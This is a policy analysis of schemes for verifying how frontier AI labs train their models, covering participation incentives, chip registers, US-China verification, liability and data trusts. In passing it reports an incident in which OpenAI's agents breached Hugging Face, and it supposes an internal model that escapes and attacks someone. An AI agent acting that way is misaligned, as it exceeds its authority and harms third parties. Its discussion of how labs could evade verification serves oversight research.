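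Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied the same difficulty among countries, which have no higher authority to make them keep a treaty. Such a treaty lasts only if each country prefers to stay in, and threatening to punish deserters works only if the other countries would want to carry out the punishment. One of Barrett's two models is a "renegotiation-proof" repeated game, meaning that the countries would not agree to call off a punishment when it was due.

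In the six-lab game with gains of 2k, a group of four members could last. If one left, the other three would each lose 2 by continuing, so they would disband and the leaver would get 0 instead of 1. A group of five would not last, because if one left, the other four would still gain by continuing, and the leaver would get 8 instead of 4. The likely result is therefore four members with 1 each and two outsiders with 8 each, for a total of 20, less than half of the 42 that all six would share in a full scheme. Even this outcome depends on verification, because a member could otherwise break the limits without anyone noticing.

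When many countries share the resource, both of Barrett's models similarly suggest that treaties achieve little more than countries would without cooperating. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) later proved that a self-enforcing agreement can sustain full cooperation among only a "small" number of countries. What counts as small depends on the problem, so three countries can be too many and 200 can be few enough. The small number of labs therefore does not guarantee that they can cooperate easily.

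A scheme could attract more members by requiring less of them. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes the International Plant Protection Convention, which had 81 signatories and sets no minimum number. The convention is weaker than the regional agreements on the same subject, one of which has a committee that can recommend import restrictions by majority vote. A proof-of-training standard that covered only one training run per lab, chosen by the lab, might also attract nearly everyone, but it would give rivals little reason to trust one another.

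Penalties for outsiders can solve the free-rider problem. With gains of 2k, a penalty of more than 3 would stop labs from leaving a full scheme, and a penalty of more than 8 would make joining worthwhile even for the first lab. The members can't fine a competitor, so the penalty would have to come from a government, or from customers and suppliers who prefer to deal with members. Labs in the same country share a government that can enforce an agreement, unlike Barrett's countries or labs in rival countries.

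### Does silence expose the labs that refuse?

A scheme might need no penalties if staying out already looked suspicious. Sanford Grossman made an argument of this kind in a 1981 article on warranties and product quality, as did Milgrom (1981) in *Good News and Bad News*. Milgrom considers a salesman who can report, conceal or be vague about several pieces of data on a product, but can't lie about them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product. If reporting is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume that whatever he withholds is very bad news. The salesman then does best by revealing everything.

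Suppose every lab has a score for carefulness, spread evenly from 0 to 100, which it can prove but not fake. If all labs stayed silent, the audience would assume each scored 50, the average. Every lab above 50 would then gain by publishing its score. The labs that remained silent would average 25, so those above 25 would publish as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a lab with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by publishing.

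Unravelling stops early if publishing has large drawbacks, which could include the risk of exposing trade secrets as well as the expense. Suppose the drawbacks are equivalent to losing 10 points. When all labs below 20 stay silent, the audience gives a silent lab 10. A lab that scores exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether it publishes or not. A lab that scores 15 would end up with 5 if it published, so it stays silent and gets 10. If the drawbacks are equivalent to losing 30 points, all labs below 60 stay silent, and the audience can't distinguish a fairly careful lab with 55 from a reckless one with 5.

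| Change to the example | Labs that stay silent |
|---|---|
| None | Only those that score 0 |
| Publishing costs 10 | Those below 20 |
| Publishing costs 30 | Those below 60 |
| Half of the labs are unable to prove their score | All of those, and the others below about 41 |
| Half of the audience gives every silent lab 50 | Those below about 33 |

A lab with a low score can also stay silent and pass for one that has no means of proving anything. If half of the labs lack the means and their average score is 50, a lab does better by staying silent when it scores below about 41. If only a tenth lack the means, that cut-off falls to about 24, so a lab that scores 35 does better by proving it. Nobody has yet run a complete proof for a frontier model, so outsiders can infer almost nothing from a lab's silence now. The excuse of having no means of proof will become less believable as more labs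 produce proofs, so early participants could make refusal more informative even if they can't make the others join.

Milgrom's other condition, that the audience can detect withholding, may be harder to meet. A lab could publish an excellent proof for one training run and not disclose others. A customer who didn't know about the other runs would have no reason to suspect that the lab was withholding anything.

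Audiences may also be too trusting of labs that stay silent. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. If half of the audience gave every silent lab an average score, a third of labs would stay silent even if publication were free (last row of the table).

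The experiment used a simple game, and a regulator or a large corporate customer may be more suspicious than its participants were. But buyers of AI models get little of the feedback that helped those participants, since a model with an undisclosed training history can work well for years. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when information is not disclosed. For example, a public register could list every large lab, with "no proof provided" next to those that have not joined.

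Even if silence did expose every lab that refused verification, this would help customers more than rival labs. Customers could switch to another supplier, but a rival would only learn for certain that someone was still racing, which would give it more reason to race too.

### What a few participants can achieve

Shavit takes a more favourable view of partial participation. He argues that even if only some responsible companies and governments take part, they benefit from proving that they follow their own rules, because this gives rivals and allies more confidence in them. Rivals then face less uncertainty and have less incentive to be reckless. He also expects verification to earn responsible companies recognition for limits they might otherwise feel forced to abandon.

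Shavit's argument is plausible in an assurance game, where a rival races out of fear, but weak against free riders. In the two-lab example with a threshold of two-thirds, a lab that sees convincing proof of its rival's restraint has good reason to slow down, even if it has not joined any scheme. The same proof would not restrain a lab that gets 6 by racing against a cautious rival and 5 by cooperating, because it would only confirm that the lab could gain by racing.

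The value of verification also depends on which labs take part. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that a leader takes more risks when a competitor is close behind. The leader would have less reason to hurry if the labs in second and third place proved they had slowed down. If only the leader slowed down, the others would catch up, and the closer race could make all of them less careful.

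For some purposes, verification is useful even if only a few labs take part. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records needs a proof only from the company selling the model. Two or three participating suppliers would give the hospital a choice.

Technical trials also need few labs. If one frontier lab tested a method on a real training run, it could measure the false-alarm rate and the slowdown at full scale. Trials could also reduce the cost of joining for later members. In the simplest version of the game, reducing that cost from 8 to 5 would lower the participation threshold from three other labs to two.

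Mutual limits need much broader participation, though how broad depends on the harm they are meant to prevent. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that a climate agreement among only the twenty or so largest emitters would help, and that emissions would still fall even if the talks split into two or three competing treaties. Partial participation helps because every tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids emitting reduces the total. Some harms from AI add up similarly. If four of six labs tested their models more thoroughly before release, the public would use fewer poorly tested models, even if the other two labs changed nothing.

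Pacing is different because the fastest lab sets the speed at which the most capable models improve. If four of six labs halved their pace but the leading lab was not among them, the frontier would advance as quickly as before. Even if the four labs could prove conclusively that they had slowed down, they would fall further behind each month and find it harder to justify staying in the agreement.

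## Which organisations have to take part?

Because the fastest developer sets the pace of the most capable AI, the number of members is a poor guide to whether a verification scheme is broad enough. Who has to join depends on what the scheme is for:

| Purpose | Who has to take part |
|---|---|
| Choosing a model to buy | The developer of that model |
| Enforcing a national compute limit | Every developer training in that country, and the firms that sell or rent them chips |
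| A mutual limit among the leading US labs | All labs near the frontier, including any that release nothing, and their suppliers |
| Slowing the most capable AI worldwide | All of these, plus Chinese labs, developers of openly released models and state projects |

A single outsider can undermine either of the last two. The harm depends on what the members can't find out about the outsider and how soon it could match their best models.

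### Labs already at the frontier

A limit on training among US labs needs Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to take part. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI, Google and Meta were also ahead of the best Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If one of the four stayed out, the others would not know whether it was training a larger model, and it could do so without first having to catch up.

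Cooperation between even two labs has been hard to arrange. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Those tests would have covered finished models, which reveal little about training.

A lab that used its models only internally would be harder to notice. It would have no customers who could ask for a proof and no public benchmark scores for rivals to watch. Its models might already be ahead of every released model. Some laws would not cover it either. China's binding rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

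*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors assess whole organisations, including their internal use of models, and calls for incentives that reach all frontier labs, including those abroad. This helps with labs that agree to an audit, but if a lab refuses, the first evidence would probably have to come from whoever sold or rented it the chips.

### Open-weight and Chinese developers

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. If the developer doesn't take part, nobody else can tell from the weights how much compute it used, or whether the model learned from another company's model. A release is also permanent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports. Even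 if the developer had a certificate, it would cover only the original file, because a modified copy has a different hash.

Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of how far open-weight models trail and of how far China trails overlap. These estimates usually measure the lag from the date a leading closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. In September, Mozilla estimated 4.4 months using data on how long a task models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

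*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the gap. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its score matched one that a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a scheme that covered only Chinese developers of open-weight models would leave out Amazon.

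The lag is longer for some abilities. In an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, AISI estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. An agreement meant to delay AI hacking tools would have a little more time than one about general ability.

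US government estimates of how far Chinese labs trail US labs are also higher than others. The government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026 and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap, and that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported a forecast that the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese labs were losing access to rented chips and US labs were making their models harder to distil.

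These lags limit how long the members of a scheme could slow down before an outsider drew level. Suppose the outsider is L months behind and has been advancing at the same speed as the members. If they slow to a fraction s of that speed and it doesn't, it catches up after L / (1 − s) months:

| Outsider's lag at the start | Members stop | Members halve their speed | Members slow by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
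| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

Catching up could take longer, because outsiders learn from the leaders' models and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. The leaders may also have private models well ahead of their public ones, as Raschka notes. But Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If that continued, the gap would close even without a slowdown.

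Foreign labs also know little about how Chinese developers train. China's regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public services, but that gives foreign labs no evidence. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside any release in the past year. Those reports would not show how much compute a lab had used.

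### State projects

None of these estimates covers a secret government project. Such a project could start from an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier, or from stolen weights with no lag. A voluntary scheme among companies cannot make a government join, so its members would depend on other governments to find such a project through intelligence or inspections agreed by treaty.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes a more ambitious possibility, in which countries move some advanced AI development into a joint international project and ban it elsewhere. Each country would then need evidence that the others had not kept their own projects.

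### Chipmakers, cloud providers and a register of chips

To find a lab's undeclared chips, a verifier needs a register, compiled from suppliers' records, of who owns each advanced chip and where it is. If sellers' records show that a lab bought 200,000 H100s and the lab declares 199,000, the verifier can ask about the other 1,000, which might be broken or in storage. But about 785 H100s are enough for a hidden run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so a register that missed just 0.4% of this lab's chips could conceal such a run.

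Such a register is feasible because few firms make the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief on verification says that one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. If TSMC and the companies that design the chips reported their output, a register of new chips would be nearly complete from the start. Chips sold earlier would be harder to trace, because their owners may have resold or moved them.

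A cloud provider may rent the same chip to a lab one week and a bank the next, so the verifier needs to know who used each chip and when, as well as who owns it. In the reporting system that the brief describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud provider would check for this notification before supplying the chips. If a large provider stayed out, a lab could train on its chips without appearing in anyone's records. The brief also notes that labs could get around tracking by renting from a provider in a country outside the system.

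Governments and suppliers have begun to build parts of a register, mainly to stop chips reaching China. Customers install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software to record the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that specialist cloud providers outside the United States would have to use it, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns*. The system covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as Shavit's 2023 calculations assumed for a single lab.

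Shortly before the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. The new rule also leaves out US providers, and a voluntary scheme among US labs would need to cover their chips first. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal what it is computing.

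US law does not yet require such tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law (TechRadar, *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, but it had not become law by early December, when some lawmakers hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). A third bill, which would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their reports lead to, has passed only the Senate (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*).

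In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for checks that could be in place within about a year. These cover where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. The US export-control agency, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same methods could help monitor international agreements on AI, and the checks on use would be the closest to a proof of training.

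The commercial incentive to evade a register is strong. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 internationally but reportedly for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. The same article reports that Nvidia has told foreign cloud providers they must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Nvidia could use the same leverage to make registration a condition of sale.

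However, export controls may make a worldwide register harder to complete. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, which Nvidia's software does not track. If more Chinese labs do the same, a US register will reveal less about them. A worldwide register will need Huawei's records too.

### Verification between the United States and China

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI, and the US proposed a system for notifying each other of some security incidents. They have little information to exchange so far. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither country's leading AI companies currently supply what such a channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires those companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and China divides oversight among several agencies.

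Proposals for verification differ mainly in how much they would require of the inspected country. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask for the most physical access. Foreign inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. This could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Because several small sites can now train one model together, Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, and inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites.

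Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be fast enough to send answers to users but not for the much larger exchanges that training across many groups requires. The monitored country would have to accept physical changes to its data centres but could keep its code private.

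The UN brief proposes starting with less intrusive steps, such as self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify. Later steps include power meters that detect tampering, and neutral data centres that rival countries build and guard together. The countries would also have to let one another audit the hardware and software for hidden backdoors. The brief warns that even basic facts, such as a data centre's location or capacity, could reveal military secrets.

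In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) turn the goals of an agreement into concrete claims that someone can check. They then discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, without committing to a single method. They want the US and China to develop verification tools in a way that both trust, and they say that finding arrangements acceptable to both will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

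All three works support verification in principle, but they disagree about how soon it could work. Scher and Thiergart consider it "likely feasible" for many agreements, even at short notice. Most of the methods they review need years of research, but they let physical access substitute for the missing technology. In the UN brief, intrusive access is likely to meet resistance, so verification has to rely more on hardware. Experts' estimates for that hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, despite deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It finds that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, using special-purpose hardware and one data centre that both sides had verified.

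The brief's system of checks by cloud providers has another weakness when the governments involved are rivals. A provider can expose a company that hides a training run from its government, but it is much less likely to expose a run that the provider's own government ordered. Scher and Thiergart plan for this second case.

Whether either government would accept any of this depends partly on what it expects a lead in AI to bring. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on security policy, considers an agreement to declare in advance all training runs above a set size. Both countries might want such warning if they expected a small lead to be temporary, but either would have a strong reason to hide its largest runs if it thought a lead would bring lasting dominance.

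### Starting with a few labs or waiting for China

The best argument for waiting is that a rival only a few months behind could overtake. US Vice President Vance made a version of this argument when asked about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). By the calculation above, members that halved their speed would lose a four-month lead in eight months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that this would matter beyond lost sales, because authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to repress people on an unprecedented scale and to change the balance of power between countries.

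People who favour starting with a small group can point to nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones, but only with substantial preparation. That preparation includes building an initial, incomplete system, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. If the leading labs waited for China before building anything, they would have no tested methods or experienced inspectors in the event of a sudden agreement.

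The argument for waiting applies much more strongly to limits on training than to verification. Even if Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proof slowed the members' progress by 10%, the upper end of the estimated range, a rival four months behind would need 40 months to catch up. The leading US labs could therefore start keeping records and letting outsiders check them now, while accepting a cap on training only if China takes part. Fist, Khan and colleagues take a similar position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They recommend funding verification technology and extending the US lead to gain time and bargaining power, but they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

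A standard designed only by US labs could still be hard to extend to China. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. A scheme built on Nvidia's tracking software would strengthen that suspicion. Cryptographic proofs may be easier to agree on. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong supports giving outsiders proof without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong writes that cryptography can already do this, which is true of simpler calculations but not yet of a full frontier training run. US labs that start alone could keep it possible for China to join by choosing methods that don't require trust in US chips and inviting Chinese researchers to try to break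 those methods.

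## What would lead a lab to join, and what would keep it out?

A leading US lab that started alone would immediately take on the burdens of joining, while any benefit from its rivals' restraint would come later, if at all. The first lab to join therefore needs a reward that doesn't depend on what the others do, and that reward has to make up for burdens well beyond computing.

### Slower training and less freedom for engineers

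If a full proof adds 2–10% to the cost of training, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate, a $100 million run would cost $2 million to $10 million more. A lab that can't get extra chips would have to train for longer instead. If each step took 8% longer, a 100-day run would end eight days late. That delay would hardly matter to a lab several months ahead, but a lab whose closest rival is a week behind could lose its lead.

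The proof would also restrict how engineers work. When a run goes wrong, they often go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip the data that seems to have caused the problem. Under a scheme that fixes the data order in advance, they would have to record every such change, and the verifier would have to decide whether it was a repair or a way to slip in undeclared data. Frequent updates would add to this work. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers already change their models' weights almost weekly. At that rate, a lab might have to prepare about fifty small records a year for one model.

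Current designs don't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, and a frontier lab would be unlikely to give up either to get a certificate. The first labs to join would probably prove only what the methods can handle and leave the rest to ordinary auditors.

### Trade secrets

The simplest checks require a lab to show the verifier its data mix and settings. These may have taken the lab years to work out, and a rival that saw them could copy them in weeks. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) expect labs to hesitate for this reason. Encrypting the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the verifier has to decrypt them to repeat the training. The paper suggests that the verifier work in secret, or that outside verifiers accept a legal duty of secrecy.

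Labs treat even the basic facts about a training run as confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. A compute certificate would consist almost entirely of such information. A zero-knowledge proof could hide the data and settings, but publishing the compute total would still give rivals an idea of how large the lab's next model is.

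Trusted evaluators face limits too. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It withheld customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. If the restriction covers the number of weights, METR's team can't calculate training compute by the usual formula.

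### xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law

xAI has gone to court over a far smaller disclosure than a training transcript. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). xAI sued three days before the law took effect, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and arguing that its datasets are valuable because they are not public (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The suit relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, describes xAI's complaints that competitors would get a look at how it builds its models and that the state is forcing it to speak.

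xAI has lost so far. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in a brief that Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes. At the hearing on 18 November, the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), so the law remains in force.

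Supporters of the law think xAI exaggerates. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) compare the summary to an ingredient label and point out that developers don't have to reveal source code, weights or trade secrets. Other labs have been less hostile. CAIDP, which backs the law, reports in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply.

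The case is a warning for any scheme that relies on public records, but it doesn't show that xAI would refuse every form of proof. A company could consistently object to a public summary and still let a verifier bound to secrecy check its data. xAI's complaint about forced speech also wouldn't apply to a voluntary scheme.

### A record that could become evidence

A verified record of training data could help people who sue the lab. AB 2013 might let an illustrator learn which dataset a developer used and when the developer collected it, but Popular AI explains that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works. A training transcript would, in effect, contain such a list, and US courts can order a company to produce records relevant to a case. The lab would find it hard to dispute a record that it had committed to before training and that an auditor had checked. If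 the standard required the lab to keep the data while the model was in use, the lab also couldn't delete the record as a matter of routine.

The record could also clear a lab of a false accusation, but this is harder than confirming a true one. Finding one copy of a novel in the dataset proves that the lab included it. To prove that the novel was absent, the lab would also have to search for reformatted and partial copies, because a hash matches only an identical file.

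The size of this risk depends on copyright law, which US courts have not settled. A federal judge held that Meta's training on books by 13 bestselling authors without their consent was fair use. If that ruling stands, a record of those books would be fairly harmless. The authors asked for permission to appeal, arguing that courts had already reached different answers (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). Until higher courts decide, a lab's lawyers have good reason to advise against creating such a record. Labs that licensed most of their data face less risk and might join sooner.

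Joining a standard with competitors could expose a lab to antitrust claims. AI users have already brought a proposed class action accusing the leading AI platforms of breaking antitrust law through their collaboration (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

### Brundage's triad

Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, argues that governing frontier AI requires safety and security standards, incentives for the leading developers to follow them, and evidence that they do. A proof of training is a form of evidence, but it doesn't give a lab a reason to produce one, so a scheme with excellent proofs and no incentives could still have no members.

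Brundage would prefer a US federal law with fines for violators, but he also wants several independent "demand signals", meaning pressures to meet a standard. His examples are purchasing requirements set by governments and companies, investors' checks before large investments and loans, insurers' criteria, consumers' choices based on independent scorecards, and conditions on importing restricted goods such as advanced chips. A company that doesn't worry about lawsuits may worry about its insurance premiums. With several signals, a lab would also gain less by winning over any one of the bodies applying pressure.

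Brundage offers these as options and does not claim that they already work. None of them can yet reward a complete proof of a frontier run, because no lab has produced one. Liability protection and access to data, which other researchers have proposed, can be added to the list:

| Inducement | Who can offer it | Position in late 2026 | What it would reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from liability | A state or federal legislature | Ball's 2025 proposal | A general safety audit |
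| Government purchasing | Agencies that buy AI | Agencies buy AI, but a proof-of-training condition would be new | Whatever the contract names |
| Insurance terms | Insurers | Cyber insurance exists, but a discount for proofs would be new | Mostly a general audit |
| Investors' checks | Investors and lenders | Checks on finances and legal risks are routine | Mostly a general audit |
| Customers' demands | Companies and consumers | Large customers often ask about security | A label or audit they recognise |
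| Access to chips | Chipmakers and exporting governments | Nvidia sets tracking conditions for some foreign cloud providers | Knowledge of where chips are and who uses them |
| Access to data | A public data trust | Chan and colleagues' 2023 proposal | Proof of training itself |

### Protection from liability

In Ball's plan, a legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies to set safety and security standards. AI developers can opt into oversight by one of these bodies, which audits them once a year. In return, nobody can sue a certified developer in tort (the law of compensation for harm) for damage that other people cause by misusing its models. A developer loses this protection if it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

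Suppose a proof of training adds $5 million to the cost of a $100 million run, and joining would protect the lab from a possible $500 million liability. The lab breaks even if joining removes a 1% chance of that loss, because 1% of $500 million is $5 million. More generally, joining pays if

p × L > C + q × D

A lab gains financially from joining if the expected reduction in its liability exceeds the overhead plus any expected increase in damages from other cases, such as copyright suits. For a $500 million liability and no added copyright risk, joining must reduce the probability of liability by 0.4 percentage points to cover $2 million in overhead, or by 2 points to cover $10 million. With $5 million in overhead, the break-even reduction is 1 point, but it rises to 2 points if the training record also adds half a percentage point to the lab's chance of losing a $1 billion copyright case.

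The copyright term matters because Ball's plan would not remove it. The plan protects certified labs only from tort claims, not from liability under statutes such as copyright law, so they could presumably still face the full damages. Labs would also remain liable for harm from their own use of their models, such as an internal model that escapes and attacks someone. The plan therefore probably would not have protected OpenAI from liability when its own agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026.

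The plan also doesn't specifically reward a proof of training. Ball lists checking training data for security vulnerabilities as a safeguard that governance might include, but leaves the private bodies to set the standards. If one of these bodies accepted a $1 million general audit that removed the same 1% risk, a lab would choose the audit and save $4 million. The proof would be worth the extra money only if it removed a further 0.8% chance of the loss. A legislature that wanted proofs would have to ask for them or offer more protection to labs that provide them.

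The size of the reward is also uncertain. If courts would never have held developers responsible for their customers' misuse, protection from such claims is worth nothing. Ball thinks some liability almost certainly applies already and that the results would be hard to predict. Lawmakers might also limit the protection. Ball suggests it could cover only incidents with, for example, less than $500 million in property damage, which would exclude the $500 million loss described above. A broad exemption would attract more labs but leave some victims unable to sue anyone who could pay.

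If the commission found a private body negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer under that body would lose protection. Ball intends this to stop labs from choosing the most lenient overseer. But a careful lab could lose its protection because of a careless one under the same body, so it would want to know how the other members behaved.

### Buyers, insurers and investors

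A government agency could require a proof of training in its contracts, and Brundage specifically mentions defence purchasing. A defence ministry might care where a model's training data came from, and it already has staff and buildings for handling secrets. One contract could persuade a single lab to join. But the agency might hesitate if only one lab qualified, because there would be no competing bidder to hold down the price.

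Customers could reward a lab for joining by buying more from it. Chan and colleagues propose a certificate similar to a Fair Trade label and set out three conditions for it to work: customers can tell certified developers from others, some of them care, and those who care spend enough to cover the added cost. They think the third is still uncertain. A lab that keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue as profit would need $10 million in extra sales to cover $5 million of overhead. According to Whitmer and Rashkovich, xAI has argued in court that consumers don't care about training data. Companies in regulated industries probably care more, and Ball expects a good reputation with them could matter more to labs than a government fine.

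An insurer could charge verified labs less, but only if it expected them to make fewer claims. A certificate that a run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP gives little indication of whether customers will misuse the model. An audit of the lab's safeguards is more relevant. Insurers usually set prices using the records of many similar policyholders, but there are only a handful of frontier labs. The discount may also be too small. On a hypothetical premium of $20 million, 10% off would save $2 million, less than half the overhead in the example. Brundage doubts that cyber insurance has been a great success.

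Insurers have more influence when they can refuse cover. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, US liability law became so unpredictable that makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to get insurance at all. If something similar happened with AI, a lab might accept an intrusive audit to get insured.

Investors can ask a lab for almost anything before they fund it, whether or not other labs take part. They would want to know how likely the lab is to lose a copyright case, and a verified data record would help them judge. A lab with doubtful data would prefer that investors not find out. Investors also have less leverage over a lab with several eager backers, because it can choose the one that asks the fewest questions.

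### Chips and data

Chips offer the most direct leverage, because a lab can't train without them. Nvidia already requires some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking software, and an exporting government could go further and demand proof of how buyers use the chips. But an export rule would have little influence on the leading US labs, which can buy chips at home. It would also give foreign labs another reason to switch to Huawei's chips.

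Access to data is the only inducement in the table designed around a proof of training. Chan and colleagues propose a national public trust that would collect internet data and human feedback, then license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. A developer that signed up would have to train on the trust's data alone. The trust would check this in stages:

1. It hides secret pairs of inputs and responses in the data. A model trained on the data should give the secret response to each input, which indicates that the developer used it.
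2. It asks for a proof of learning, confirms that the starting weights look random, and retrains selected segments to check that the developer used no other data.
3. It gives a hash of the final weights to the developer's cloud provider, which refuses to run a different model.

Each stage has gaps. Chan and colleagues don't know whether any way of hiding the pairs would meet all their requirements, which include being hard to detect and not making the model worse. Researchers have broken proof of learning since it first appeared. The last check doesn't work for a lab that runs models on its own hardware, though the trust could ask the deployed model and the verified one the same secret questions and compare their answers.

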